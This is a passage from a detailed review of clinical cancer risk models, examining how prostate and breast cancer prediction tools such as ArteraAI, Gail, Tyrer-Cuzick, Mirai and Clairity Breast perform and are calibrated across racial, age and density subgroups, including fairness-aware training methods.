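| No metastases, clear lymph nodes | 3% | 11% |
| No metastases, affected lymph nodes | 11% | 20% |
| Metastases, low volume | 27% | 43% |
| Metastases, high volume | 48% | 68% |

At every stage, even when the cancer had spread widely, a man with a high score was more likely to die of his cancer than a man with a lower score and a similar amount of disease.

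When five-year risks are converted to cumulative hazards, the top quarter's hazard was 3.8 times that of the other men in the first row and 1.7 to 1.9 times in the other three rows. The score therefore separated men best in the group most like those used to build it, although the interval for the 11% figure runs from 7% to 15%. The drop from 3.54 in the 318 men to 1.40 in STAMPEDE is harder to interpret because each study may have measured the standard deviation in its own patients, in which case one step on the scale represents different amounts of risk in the two studies. The hazard ratio for prostate cancer death in the original five trials was 1.6, much closer to STAMPEDE's.

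Absolute risk changed far more. A man with high-volume metastases and a score in the lower three quarters had a 48% risk of dying of the cancer within five years, more than four times the risk of a man with a top-quarter score, no metastases and clear nodes. The algorithm has no input for the number or site of metastases, so it cannot give both men the right probability. Applying a risk estimate made for localised cancer to metastatic cancer would badly underestimate deaths, even though the ranking still worked.

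Artera has dealt with this by recalibrating. In June 2026, it announced a version of the test for metastatic cancer that has not yet become resistant to hormone therapy (Artera, 2026). A sample report shows two curves that convert the score into a five-year risk of prostate cancer death, one for high-volume and one for low-volume disease. The company estimated them from 542 STAMPEDE men who received abiraterone, some with enzalutamide as well. Hsiao and colleagues proposed a similar approach for PREDICT Breast, with separate baselines for racial groups rather than stages. Because Artera fitted the curves to these men, their calibration needs to be tested in other patients, preferably including men treated more recently, since STAMPEDE stopped recruiting for these trials in March 2016.

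Missing slides are another weakness. The STAMPEDE analysis included only 61% of the 5,213 eligible men, because the others lacked the data for a score. *Digital Pathology-based Artificial Intelligence Biomarker Validation in Metastatic Prostate Cancer* reports that 456 of 790 men had usable data in CHAARTED, a second trial of metastatic cancer. If hospitals with poorer archives treat different kinds of patients, the results will not represent those patients. The STAMPEDE abstract gives no results by race, so it does not show whether the gap between the hazard ratios of African American and other men persists in advanced disease.

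The score may soon influence treatment more directly. Parker, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal artificial intelligence prediction of abiraterone efficacy*, found that it predicted how much abiraterone helped STAMPEDE men with very high-risk cancer but no metastases. They suggest that doctors could use it to choose who gets the drug. If the score distinguishes less well among African American men, some of them would then be wrongly given or denied abiraterone. Prostate Cancer UK and other charities, the Medical Research Council (a British public funding body), Artera and several drug companies funded the first STAMPEDE study, and Artera employees were among its authors.

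### Rebalancing the training data by race

When a model fails in a minority group, the usual explanation is that the training data contained too few members of that group. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Predicted Survival After Radical Prostatectomy Varied by Race* describes a direct test of this explanation by a team led by the urologist Madhur Nayan. The team used data on 68,630 men who had had their prostate removed, taken from the National Cancer Database, a registry of American hospital patients. The men were 84% White, 12% African American and 4% from other groups. The model classified each man as likely or unlikely to die within five years.

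The team trained the same type of model on the full data, on each racial group alone, and on an artificially balanced sample with equal numbers from each group. It then tested the models on men held back from training, using the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value (PPV):

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

| Men tested | Died within 5 years | F1, trained on all men | F1, trained on own group | F1, trained on balanced data |
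| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| African American | 10% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| White | 8% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Other | 5% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The model did best in African American men, although they made up only an eighth of the data. Rebalancing changed nothing at this level of precision, and training on African American men alone raised their score only from 0.5 to 0.6. The balanced sample must have contained only about 8,000 men, because the smallest group set its size. A model trained on roughly an eighth of the data did as well as one trained on all of it, so the predictors probably limited accuracy, rather than the shortage of patients.

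The F1 score also exaggerates the differences between the groups, because it rises when the outcome is more common. If a model caught half the deaths in every group and wrongly flagged 5% of the survivors, its F1 score would be 0.51 where 10% of men die, 0.48 where 8% die and 0.41 where 5% die, which is almost exactly the published pattern. The model's higher score in African American men therefore mostly reflects their higher death rate, though not entirely, because the real model's sensitivity was also highest in African American men and lowest in the third group.

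*Survival After Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer* (Carbunaru, Neshatvar and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how the F1 score can mislead when the outcome is common. Its model of five-year death after bladder removal had an F1 score of 0.860, but predicting death for everyone would have scored 0.854 because three quarters of the patients died. Fairness corrections raised the equalized odds ratio, for which 1 means equal error rates in every group, from 0.619 to as much as 0.750, but the model remained barely more informative than predicting death for everyone.

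### Two ways to train a network for fairness

Nayan later joined a New York team that changed the training method rather than the data. In *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models*, Do, Ranganath and colleagues (2026) predicted death from any cause among 418,968 men from the same registry who had had their prostate removed. The inputs included age, PSA, grade, stage, comorbidity, insurance, and the income and education level of each man's area, but not race.

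The standard network gives each man x a score f(x), the logarithm of his relative death rate. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = −(1/n) × Σᵢ [ f(xᵢ) − ln Σⱼ exp f(xⱼ) ]

The outer sum covers the n men who died. For each of them, the inner sum covers everyone still under observation when he died, including him. Suppose three men are under observation, with scores of 1, 0 and 0. If the first man dies next, the network's probability for that event was e/(e + 2), or 58%, and the loss is 0.55. If the second man dies instead, the probability was 21% and the loss is 1.55. Because White men account for most of the deaths, their deaths contribute most of the total loss.

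The first fairness method adds a penalty:

L_fair = L + Σₖ (f̄ₖ − f̄)²

Here f̄ₖ is the average score in racial group k and f̄ is the average for all men. If a group's average score is 0.4 above the overall average, which corresponds to a death rate about 1.5 times as high, the penalty is 0.16. The network can reduce the penalty by moving the group's scores closer to everyone else's.

The penalty is the same whether or not the group dies at a higher rate. In this cohort, Black men had lower survival than White men, and Hispanic and Asian men had higher survival, so a network that predicted survival accurately for every group would be penalized. The method favors equal average predictions across groups, which is a different aim from calibration in each group and usually conflicts with it.

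The second method is group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO. It calculates the loss separately for each group and trains on whichever is largest:

L_group = maxₖ { −(1/nₖ) × Σᵢ [ f(xᵢ) − ln Σⱼ exp f(xⱼ) ] }

The outer sum now covers only the nₖ deaths in group k, while the inner sum still covers men of every race. If the loss per death is 3.3 for Black men and 2.9 for White men, the next adjustment is chosen only to reduce the loss for Black men. Once another group has the largest loss, training switches to that group. Unlike the penalty, this method does not push groups towards equal risk. But the group with the largest loss may be the one whose deaths are hardest to predict from the available data, which training cannot change.

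Do and colleagues add the whole cohort as an extra group, k = 0, which they say protects the overall fit. As the formula stands, it cannot, because the cohort's loss is the average of the groups' losses, weighted by their deaths, and so is never larger than the largest of them. The extra group would never be chosen unless all the losses were equal.

Small groups also make fairness training harder. The team trained the network on batches of 128 men. A random batch would contain on average about 17 Black men and two or three Asian men, and in most batches none of the Asian men would have died. The estimate of which group is worst off would therefore be very noisy.

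### What the fairness training changed

Do and colleagues measure ranking mainly with a cross-group c-index, which compares men in one group with men outside it. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed survival, in percentage points.

| Group | Men | c-index, standard | c-index, penalty | c-index, GroupDRO | Calibration error, standard | Calibration error, penalty | Calibration error, GroupDRO |
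| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 328,937 | 0.699 | 0.689 | 0.693 | 42.9 | 42.9 | 43.9 |
| Black | 55,275 | 0.678 | 0.692 | 0.696 | 51.8 | 46.8 | 29.9 |
| Hispanic | 18,648 | 0.689 | 0.693 | 0.697 | 38.5 | 49.0 | 34.5 |
| Asian | 7,846 | 0.696 | 0.702 | 0.707 | 36.3 | 43.1 | 41.3 |
| Other | 8,262 | 0.686 | 0.698 | 0.692 | 37.9 | 44.1 | 29.3 |

GroupDRO raised the c-index for Black men by 0.018, so the network ranked 18 more of every 1,000 pairs correctly. The c-index for White men fell by 0.006 with GroupDRO and 0.010 with the penalty, and the c-index for the whole cohort fell from 0.694 to 0.689 with GroupDRO and 0.688 with the penalty. Do and colleagues consider this small loss ethically justified. When only men of the same race were compared, GroupDRO raised the c-index for Black men from 0.681 to 0.693 and lowered it for White men from 0.690 to 0.688.

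The cross-group figure for White men covers, by the paper's formula, every pair of a White man and a man from another group. Both methods lowered that figure, so they made the network slightly worse, on average, at ranking minority men against White men. The minority groups' cross-group gains must then come mainly from pairs of men from two different minority groups, such as a Black man and a Hispanic man, which are only about 7% of the cross-group pairs. The standard network's errors were most damaging in these pairs, because it underestimated risk for Black men and overestimated it for Hispanic men. But if a hospital used the scores to allocate extra support, as Do and colleagues imagine, most comparisons would involve a White patient.

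Another of their results points the other way. They sorted men into high, middle and low predicted risk and compared actual survival by race within each category. With the standard network, Black men in the high-risk category died significantly sooner than other men, and Hispanic men lived significantly longer than White men. With either fairness method, the differences between races were no longer significant. This comparison comes closer to testing calibration than any c-index does, and because the samples are large, the lack of a significant difference is more informative here than in the ArteraAI study. However, the paper does not give the size of the remaining survival differences.

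The calibration errors most likely come from a mistake in computing either the survival probabilities or the error itself. An average error of 43 points would make the network useless for advising patients. PREDICT Breast's error of 5 to 10 points among young Swedish women was already considered poor. The standard network's integrated Brier score, an average squared error, was 0.287, which is worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% for every man at all times would score. Do and colleagues estimated the baseline hazard with a standard formula that makes the expected number of deaths match the observed number in the data it is applied to, so errors this large should not occur. The c-indices are unaffected because ranking does not use the baseline.

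If the calibration figures are at least comparable with each other, the penalty reduced the error by 5 points for Black men but raised it by 10.5 for Hispanic men, 6.8 for Asian men and 6.2 for the "other" group. This is roughly what a penalty for unequal averages should do. Black men in the cohort were younger (a median of 60, against 63 for White men), so the standard network probably gave them scores that were too low, and the penalty pulled these up. It also pulled Hispanic and Asian men towards the average, although they did live longer. GroupDRO did better, reducing the error by a large amount for Black men and by less for two other groups, but raising it by 5 points for Asian men and 1 for White men.

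The results also overstate how well all three networks perform, because the results table covers the full cohort, including the 80% of men used for training. The team used the other 20% to decide when to stop training. Do and colleagues say the models still need external validation.

Do and colleagues changed the training because correcting the finished model would require each patient's race at the time of prediction, which may not be available. For calibration, however, separate baselines like those proposed for PREDICT Breast have a clear advantage because they would not reduce accuracy for one group to improve it for another. They would also revive the dispute over using race as an input. Fairness training avoids that dispute only in part, because the network still uses each man's insurance, area income and hospital location, all of which differ by race in the registry.

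## Breast cancer risk models for women without cancer

Breast cancer risk models for women without cancer raise the same questions about race as the prostate biopsy calculators, and they affect far more people because any woman old enough for screening can get a score. Most predict the risk of breast cancer over the next five or ten years.

Doctors use the estimate to decide who needs more than a routine mammogram (a screening X-ray). According to RSNA's *Changes in AI Mammogram Risk Scores Over Time*, the 2026 guideline of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres, recommends that women aged 35 or older with a five-year risk above 1.7% consider an MRI scan as well as a yearly mammogram. Some women may therefore have extra scans years before routine screening starts. At a risk of 3%, American guidelines advise doctors to discuss preventive drugs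 such as tamoxifen, which can cause blood clots. A woman whose risk is underestimated may miss these options, while one whose risk is overestimated may have scans or take drugs she does not need.

### Inputs and time spans

| Model | Main inputs | Period predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gail (also called BCRAT) | Age, race, ages at first period and first birth, mother, sisters or daughters with breast cancer, number of breast biopsies, atypical hyperplasia | 5 years, lifetime |
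| Tyrer-Cuzick (also called IBIS) | Wider family history, inherited mutations, body mass index, hormonal factors, biopsy results, breast density (version 8) | 10 years, lifetime |
| BCSC version 3 | Age, race, family history, breast density, body mass index, biopsy results | 5 and 10 years |
| Mirai | Four mammogram views | Each of the next 5 years |
| Clairity Breast (also called Allix5) | Four mammogram views | 5 years |

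The Gail model, first published in 1989, combines a woman's answers into a relative risk, RR, which compares her with a woman of the same age who has none of the risk factors. If deaths from other causes are ignored, the calculation is

five-year risk = 1 − exp(−5 × h × (1 − AR) × RR)

Here h is the average yearly rate of breast cancer among women of her age and race. AR is the share of cancers that would not occur if nobody had the risk factors, so h × (1 − AR) is the rate for a woman who has none. Suppose a woman has an RR of 2.5, AR is 0.4, and 250 of every 100,000 women in her group get breast cancer each year. Her five-year risk is 1.9%, which is above the NCCN threshold. If the true rate in her group is 200 per 100,000, her risk is 1.5%, which is below the threshold.

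### Race in the questionnaire models

Both h and RR can be wrong for a group. Gail's team estimated the original relative risks in White women, and later versions of the calculator added estimates for Black, Asian American and Hispanic women. The FDA's decision summary for Clairity Breast, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, cites research showing that traditional models generally perform worse in Black women because the models' developers relied on mostly White populations.

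*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* measures how ignoring racial and ethnic differences in rates affects predictions of cancers that are already advanced at diagnosis. When the researchers removed race and ethnicity from the model, it predicted 39% too few advanced cancers among Black women who had yearly mammograms and 28% too many among Asian women. With race and ethnicity included, the predicted and observed numbers matched exactly in every group. This suggests that the researchers tested the model on the women they had built it from, so the match is little evidence of how well the full model would work elsewhere. The errors without race and ethnicity are more informative. That version of the model would give a Black woman with a true risk of 1% an estimate of about 0.6%.

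Julie Palmer of Boston University and her colleagues took the other approach and published a model for Black American women in 2021. They estimated relative risks from three studies of Black women and combined them with national incidence rates for Black women. They then tested the model on 51,798 participants in the Black Women's Health Study, of whom 1,515 developed invasive breast cancer, meaning cancer that has grown into the surrounding tissue. The model predicted 1.01 times as many cancers as occurred, but it was weak at ranking individual women by risk. Its c-statistic was 0.58, about the same as questionnaire models achieve among White women. The c-statistic was 0.63 among women under 40, who are too young for routine screening but for whom a high score could justify starting early.

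Genetic scores for breast cancer lose accuracy outside the populations used to build them, as they do in prostate cancer. The review *Breast Cancer* reports that scores developed in African American women predict these women's risk markedly better than scores derived from European data.

### Women with a family history

Doctors often offer a formal risk assessment to women whose relatives have had breast cancer. At the 2026 ASCO meeting, researchers presented the most comprehensive comparison of models in these women. Cochrane's *How accurate are breast cancer risk prediction models* covers 45 studies and pools the results for four models. BOADICEA and BRCAPRO both use detailed family histories to estimate a woman's chance of carrying a harmful mutation. The third column shows the range in which a new study's O/E ratio would probably fall.

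| Model | Pooled O/E | Expected range in a new study | C-statistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gail | 1.06 | 0.65–1.74 | 0.61 |
| Tyrer-Cuzick, all versions | 0.86 | 0.56–1.33 | 0.62 |
| Tyrer-Cuzick, version 8 | 0.90 | 0.55–1.47 | 0.64 |
| BOADICEA | 0.98 | 0.89–1.09 | 0.65 |
| BRCAPRO | 1.44 | 1.02–2.04 | 0.64 |

In the review, the Gail model was well calibrated in these women on average across studies, but in a particular clinic, between 65 and 174 cancers might occur for every 100 predicted. The model counts only mothers, sisters and daughters, so it treats a woman with several affected aunts as if she had no family history. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* lists family history as one situation in which the model can underestimate risk.

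A plausible cause of BRCAPRO's underestimate is that it accounts for mutations in only two genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2, so it gives a near-average risk to a woman whose relatives had cancer for other reasons.

BOADICEA is the only one of the four whose expected range stays close to 1. (The review prints its confidence interval as 0.90 to 1.17, which must contain an error, because a confidence interval cannot extend beyond the range expected in a new study.) The evidence for BOADICEA is thin, because no model's pooled result drew on more than ten studies, and most of the studies had a high or unclear risk of bias. According to The ASCO Post's *Cochrane Review Finds Current Breast Cancer Risk Models Have Limited Accuracy*, the investigators concluded that none of the models was accurate enough to fully support decisions tailored to individual women.

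### A previous biopsy with atypical hyperplasia

Most breast biopsies find no cancer, but some find atypical hyperplasia, a benign overgrowth of abnormal-looking cells. Women who have had it get breast cancer at about four times the usual rate. The Gail model includes the number of biopsies and whether any of them found atypical hyperplasia, a finding that multiplies its risk estimate by 1.82. It does not include the type of atypia, the number of places where it appeared or the time since the biopsy.

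Mayo Clinic researchers tested two models on the same 331 women with atypical hyperplasia, in studies published in 2008 and 2010. The Gail model predicted about 35 invasive cancers over the follow-up, but 58 occurred (O/E ratio 1.66). Tyrer-Cuzick predicted about 59 within ten years, but 31 occurred (O/E ratio 0.53). Neither model ranked the women by risk much better than chance (c-statistics 0.50 and 0.54). Tyrer-Cuzick gives atypical hyperplasia a large weight and multiplies it by the weights for other risk factors, such as family history. If family history adds little to the risk of a woman who already has atypia, multiplying the weights overestimates her risk.

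For a woman with this history, one calculator could therefore give a risk too low for a preventive drug and another a risk well above the threshold, and both would probably be wrong. It is still unclear whether image-based models do better for these women, because neither the FDA's subgroup results for Clairity Breast nor the largest validation of 2025 reports results for women with atypia separately.

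### Models that read the mammogram

Mirai, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates risk from the four standard views of a screening mammogram. *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis* describes its steps. A neural network converts each view into a list of numbers, and a second component combines the four lists. A third predicts the woman's conventional risk factors from the image, so the model can work without a questionnaire. The last component adds risk for each further year, so the five-year risk can't fall below the one-year risk. The developers trained it on 210,819 exams from 56,786 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital.

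The FDA (2025) authorised Clairity Breast in May 2025, making it the first commercial model of this kind authorised in the United States. Its developer trained it on 365,916 exams, and 8% of those with a recorded race came from Black women. Questionnaire models, by contrast, have mostly not needed regulatory approval, according to *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening*. No comparable official test by race and age exists for them.

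### Future cancers and cancers already present

Some women diagnosed with cancer within five years of a mammogram already had a tumour when it was taken. A model can score well by spotting these tumours, which is useful but differs from predicting the risk of a woman whose mammogram is clear. *Current state of mammography-based artificial intelligence for future breast cancer risk prediction* (2026) reviewed 41 studies and found a median AUC of 0.75 in those that included cancers diagnosed from the same mammogram and 0.68 in those that excluded them.

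The time pattern fits this explanation. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Imaging Biomarker Based on Mammography for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* reports that an image model had an AUC of 0.90 for cancer within one year and 0.78 within four. HospiMedica's *AI Tool Predicts Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk from Mammograms* describes a study of 158,807 mammograms that followed women's scores over time. Among women who developed cancer, the median score five to six years before diagnosis was 2.1, within the 1.8 to 2.2 range of medians for women who stayed free of cancer. It reached 6.6 at the last exam, with the steepest rise in the final two years.

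Some clinics use a risk model explicitly for detection. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes using Mirai's one-year score to choose women for faster follow-up. The researchers expected to find about 60 cancers per 1,000 exams in the top tenth of scores. Decisions about MRI or preventive drugs, however, concern women whose mammograms show nothing suspicious, and the lower AUCs apply to these women.

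The difference affects calibration even more. The FDA's review of Clairity Breast covers 77,511 exams from 44,112 women at five American sites. In the tenth of exams with the highest scores, the average predicted risk was 9.05% and the observed risk was 9.19%. This close agreement depended on tumours that were already present at the exam. When the reviewers removed the 439 exams in which a suspicious reading led to a cancer diagnosis within 90 days, the top tenth of the remaining exams had a predicted risk of 8.65% and an observed risk of 5.73%, an O/E ratio of 0.66.

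The FDA argued that this matters little, because guidelines recommend action at 1.7% or 3%, and the product's label warns that scores above 5% may be too high. That argument works for deciding whether to get an MRI, but less well for deciding whether to take a preventive drug, because a woman has to weigh the drug's benefit against its side effects. If the drug cuts the risk by 40%, it would prevent 3.5 cancers per 100 women based on the predicted risk, but 2.3 based on the observed risk.

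### Clairity Breast by race, age and density

The FDA's summary also gives results for subgroups. To test calibration, the company sorted each group's exams into ten bands of predicted risk and combined the gaps between predicted and observed risk into a single score. Perfect calibration would give a score of about 10. The second-last column, calculated from the published test values, shows the average score expected if every gap were the largest the study's protocol allowed. A group passed if its score was significantly below that average. Only the first AUC column includes cancers that were already present.

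| Group | Exams | AUC, cancers already present included | AUC, excluded | Calibration score | Score at the limit | Passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 77,072 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 95 | 142 | Yes |
| White | 34,521 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 42 | 73 | Yes |
| Black | 28,761 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 61 | 60 | No |
| Hispanic | 7,589 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 23 | 26 | No |
| Asian | 5,708 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 23 | 23 | No |
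| Under 50 | 20,091 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 73 | 49 | No |
| 50–64 | 35,124 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 56 | 71 | No |
| 65 or over | 21,857 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 70 | 61 | No |
| Dense breasts | 30,720 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 31 | 54 | No |
| Breasts not dense | 44,383 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 79 | 101 | No |

The FDA's conclusion is more favourable than this table. It names four groups in which acceptable calibration was not demonstrated: Asian women, women under 50, women aged 65 or over, and women with breast implants. This list comes from the analysis that includes cancers already present. When those cancers are excluded, White women are the only racial group that passed, and no age group did. Yet the FDA considers the analysis without them more important for harm, because an inaccurate score can do the most damage to women without a current cancer.

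As the summary says, a group can fail simply because it is small, and testing many groups makes some failures likely by chance. This may be enough to explain the failures for Asian and Hispanic women. It is less convincing for women under 50, who contributed more than 20,000 exams and whose score of 73 was well above the 49 expected at the limit, so their result looks like real miscalibration. The summary does not report whether scores were too high or too low in each group, though the results for all women suggest that high scores were too high.

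The AUC was also lower in Black women than in White women, by 0.06 with current cancers included and 0.05 without them. The study's goal was for the lower end of the AUC's 95% interval to be at least 0.64. With current cancers excluded, the interval for Black women was 0.59 to 0.66.

### Density and age

Dense breasts contain more glandular and fibrous tissue, which appears white on a mammogram, as tumours do. *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography* cites estimates that women with the densest breasts have four to six times the cancer risk of those with the least dense. Mammograms detect about 85% of tumours in fatty breasts but 51% to 71% in extremely dense ones.

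Dense tissue can hide tumours, which distorts tests of how density affects future cancer risk. A tumour hidden today may be found a year or two later and counted as a future cancer. Excluding cancers found from the first mammogram therefore removes a smaller share of the existing tumours in women with dense breasts, so their measured "future" risk includes more cancers that screening missed.

Breast density can also bias risk estimates by race. Asian women have denser breasts than White women, even after adjustment for age and body mass index, and several small studies suggest that density raises risk less in South and East Asian women. A model that applies the density weight derived from American data would overestimate their risk.

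The effect of age depends on the model. The review *Breast Cancer* reports that a version of Tyrer-Cuzick with density and a genetic score had an AUC of 0.69 in younger women and 0.57 in older women. BOADICEA with a genetic score had AUCs of 0.70 and 0.65, respectively. Image models can show the opposite pattern. In the largest recent test, described below, the AUC was 0.76 in women up to age 50 and 0.80 in older women, probably because younger women have denser breasts. *Deep Learning Approaches with Digital Mammography for Evaluating Breast Cancer Risk* cites a study in which the questionnaire models Gail, BCSC and Tyrer-Cuzick gave inconsistent recommendations, particularly for women in their forties.

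### The large validations of 2025 and 2026

| Cohort | Women | Cancers | Image model's AUC or c-index | Calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British Columbia | 206,929 | 4,168 | 0.78 (5 years) | Good overall, not given by group |
| Kaiser Permanente | 82,957 | 2,471 | 0.66 (10 years) | Not in the abstract |
| Mayo Clinic | 12,308 | 250 | 0.71 (5 years) | O/E 0.96 for all cancers, 0.68 for invasive ones |

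In the largest study, *Validation of a Dynamic Risk Prediction Model Incorporating Prior Mammograms*, Jiang, Bennett and Colditz (2025) tested their own model on women in British Columbia's screening programme, excluding cancers diagnosed in the first six months. The AUC was 0.71 with one mammogram and rose to 0.78 with earlier mammograms from the previous four years, because the model could then use changes in the breast tissue. The AUC was 0.80 in White women, 0.77 in both East Asian and Indigenous women, and 0.75 in South Asian women. It differed little between women with a family history (0.76) and those without (0.78).

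Jiang and colleagues call this performance consistent because none of the differences between racial groups was statistically significant. But the figure for Indigenous women is based on only 39 cancers, and race was missing for 43% of the cohort. Only 521 women were recorded as Black, and 10 of them developed cancer, so the team did not analyse them separately.

*Comparative 10-year performance of mammography artificial intelligence* (2026) compared three risk scores in Kaiser Permanente members whose mammograms showed no cancer. The c-index was 0.66 for Mirai, 0.62 for the BCSC questionnaire model, 0.61 for a genetic score, and 0.70 for all three combined. The cohort included 7,256 Asian, 5,466 Latina and 3,414 Black women, but the abstract gives results only for the whole cohort. At the cohort's average rate of 3%, about 100 of the Black women would have developed cancer, too few to estimate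 the c-index precisely for them.

According to epocrates' *AI mammogram risk scores outperform existing breast cancer tools* (2026), the 10% of women with the highest scores from a Swedish team's ten-year image model included 33% of those who later developed cancer, compared with 20% to 24% for Tyrer-Cuzick, BCSC and Mirai. Most of the 8,696 women were of European ancestry, and the developers call for tests in more diverse populations.

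Calibration remains the largest gap in this literature. Of the 41 studies in the 2026 systematic review, 40 measured ranking but only six reported calibration.

### Whether image scores narrow racial gaps

Supporters of image models argue that these models can be fairer because they need no questionnaire. A woman who does not know her family history, or whose doctor never asks, still gets a score from a mammogram she was having anyway. Jiang and colleagues think this could make risk assessment available to many more women. This is a strong argument about access, but a score can be widely available without being accurate.

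Mirai's developers tested it at seven hospitals in five countries and concluded that it could bring "broad and equitable improvements in care", as The ASCO Post reports. In the same study, at Emory University in Atlanta, Mirai flagged 33.9% of Black women and 40.0% of White women who developed cancer. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk*, an independent test in Mexico, found a c-index of 0.63 among 3,110 women. The c-index was 0.63 on Hologic machines and 0.55 on another make, although only 76 women developed cancer and the confidence intervals overlap. If hospitals that serve poorer patients use different machines, a difference in performance between makes would also lead to a difference between patient groups.

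Dropping the questionnaire does not remove the two sources of error in the Gail model either. The network learns its weights from its training data, and the women in Clairity Breast's training data were mostly White. An image also contains no direct information about differences in incidence. If two groups have similar-looking mammograms but one gets cancer more often, an image-only model gives both the same risk, as the advanced-cancer model did when its developers removed race.

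The best evidence against this worry is *Generalizability of an AI-based mammogram risk score (MRS) for breast cancer* (Jiang, Bennett and colleagues, 2026). Its image score was about as strongly linked to cancer in Black, East Asian, South Asian and Indigenous women as in White women, and epocrates reports strong calibration in every group evaluated. The study covers more than 226,000 women in two North American cohorts, but its size and the groups it names suggest that most of them are the same British Columbia women. The score's developers also ran the test. The Clairity Breast results, with 28,761 exams from Black women, show a gap in both ranking and calibration. Some image models may therefore narrow racial gaps, but leaving out the questionnaire does not guarantee it.

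### One woman and a threshold of 1.7%

*Performance of clinical breast cancer risk prediction models* (2026) applied several models to the same 12,308 Mayo Clinic women, so it shows how one woman's result can depend on the model. Dividing the number of observed cancers by a model's published O/E ratio gives the number it predicted, and dividing that by the number of women gives its average predicted risk. A woman who is average for this cohort on every model would receive each model's average risk.

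| Source of the estimate | Cancers within 5 years | Average 5-year risk | Side of the 1.7% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BCSC version 3 | 181 | 1.5% | Below |
| Gail | 205 | 1.66% | Just below |
| Tyrer-Cuzick version 8 with density and genetic score | 253 | 2.1% | Above |
| Mirai | 260 | 2.1% | Above |
| Observed, all breast cancers | 250 | 2.0% | Above |
| Observed, invasive only | 176 | 1.4% | Below |

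Her doctor would raise the option of an MRI based on Mirai's estimate but not the BCSC estimate. The Gail estimate is so close to the MRI threshold that rounding to one decimal place would make them equal. None of the models puts her near the 3% threshold for preventive drugs.

The last two rows explain much of the disagreement. The Gail model predicts invasive cancer, while Mirai also predicts ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are still confined to the milk ducts and may never spread. Mirai's predicted total is almost right for both kinds together but far too high for invasive cancer alone (O/E 0.68). The NCCN guideline applies the same 1.7% threshold to both types of model, as DenseBreast-info explains, so a woman can cross it because the model also counts ductal carcinoma in situ. Mirai also overestimated the risk of all breast cancers in roughly the lower-risk half of the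 cohort, which would put some of those women over the threshold.

Even a single model can place the same woman on either side of a risk threshold. When the FDA study replaced one Clairity Breast image with another valid image from the same exam, the predicted risk changed by an average of 0.43 percentage points. The change is probably smaller for women with low scores, but a change of 0.43 points would move a woman from 1.5% to 1.9%.

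The 1.7% threshold also selects very different shares of women from one study to another. In British Columbia, 22.5% of women had a predicted risk above it, and 3.0% of them developed cancer. In the Clairity Breast study, roughly six in ten exams were above it. Part of that difference reflects higher cancer rates at the American sites, but a clinic with limited MRI capacity would have to turn away many of the women above the threshold or set a higher one.

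## Finding weak subgroups: sample size, search methods and monitoring

Jiang and colleagues had too few cancers among Black women to analyse them separately, but Khatibi (2026), in *Multimodal Survival Modeling and Fairness-Aware Clinical Machine Learning*, published results for age groups with only 11 and 13 deaths. Khatibi's model estimates a breast cancer patient's risk of dying within five years from her clinical record and the tumour's gene activity and gene copy number. Of the 380 women in the test group, 82 died within five years. The death counts below are each group's size multiplied by its published death rate.

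| Age | Women | Deaths within 5 years | AUC | Calibration slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40–50 | 63 | 11 | 0.969 | 0.233 |
| 50–60 | 83 | 13 | 0.968 | 0.291 |
| 60–70 | 117 | 23 | 0.957 | 0.327 |
| 70 or over | 94 | 29 | 0.975 | 0.348 |

These groups add up to 357 women. The other 23 were probably under 40 and too few to meet the study's minimum group size.

A calibration slope should be 1. Khatibi calls the overall slope of 0.305 mild overconfidence and concludes that no subgroup had a severe distortion. But if the slope of 0.233 is right and the intercept is zero, the model would be useless for advising anyone, because women with a predicted risk of 90% have a true risk of 63%, and women with a predicted risk of 10% have a true risk of 37%.

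Khatibi's other figures don't fit that reading either. They imply that, at a threshold of 20%, the model flagged 15 of the 63 youngest women, 11 of whom died, and that none of the 48 unflagged women died. The low predictions were therefore not too low, and the poor slope must come from the flagged women, most likely from a few survivors with predicted risks close to 100%. Khatibi's recalibration method, isotonic regression, can produce such predictions. It sorts patients into bands by score and gives everyone in a band the death rate seen there in a separate set of patients, so if everyone in the top band of that set died, the prediction is 100%. The slope depends on the logarithm of the odds, which is infinite at 100%, so one or two survivors in that band can lower it a lot. Khatibi gives confidence intervals by age for the AUC but not for the slopes.

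The AUC of 0.97 is also hard to believe. PREDICT Breast had an AUC of about 0.77 in 100,000 Dutch women. Across the four age groups, Khatibi's model missed only one of 76 deaths, although some of the women over 70 presumably died of heart attacks and strokes. Information about the outcome may have leaked into the inputs, though Khatibi says that none of them derived from it. The text also reports the AUC of 0.967 for a different model from the one named above the table. The slopes are not good evidence that the model is either fair or unfair to women in their forties.

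### How many deaths a subgroup needs

The O/E ratio needs less data than a slope, and its precision is easy to work out. If a model expects 11 deaths, chance alone will often produce 8 or 14. On a logarithmic scale, the standard error of the ratio is about 1/√O, where O is the number of observed deaths, so

95% interval ≈ O/E × exp(−1.96/√O) to O/E × exp(+1.96/√O)

| Observed deaths | Interval, as a multiple of the estimate |
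| --- | --- |
| 11 | 0.55 to 1.81 |
| 25 | 0.68 to 1.48 |
| 100 | 0.82 to 1.22 |
| 384 | 0.90 to 1.11 |
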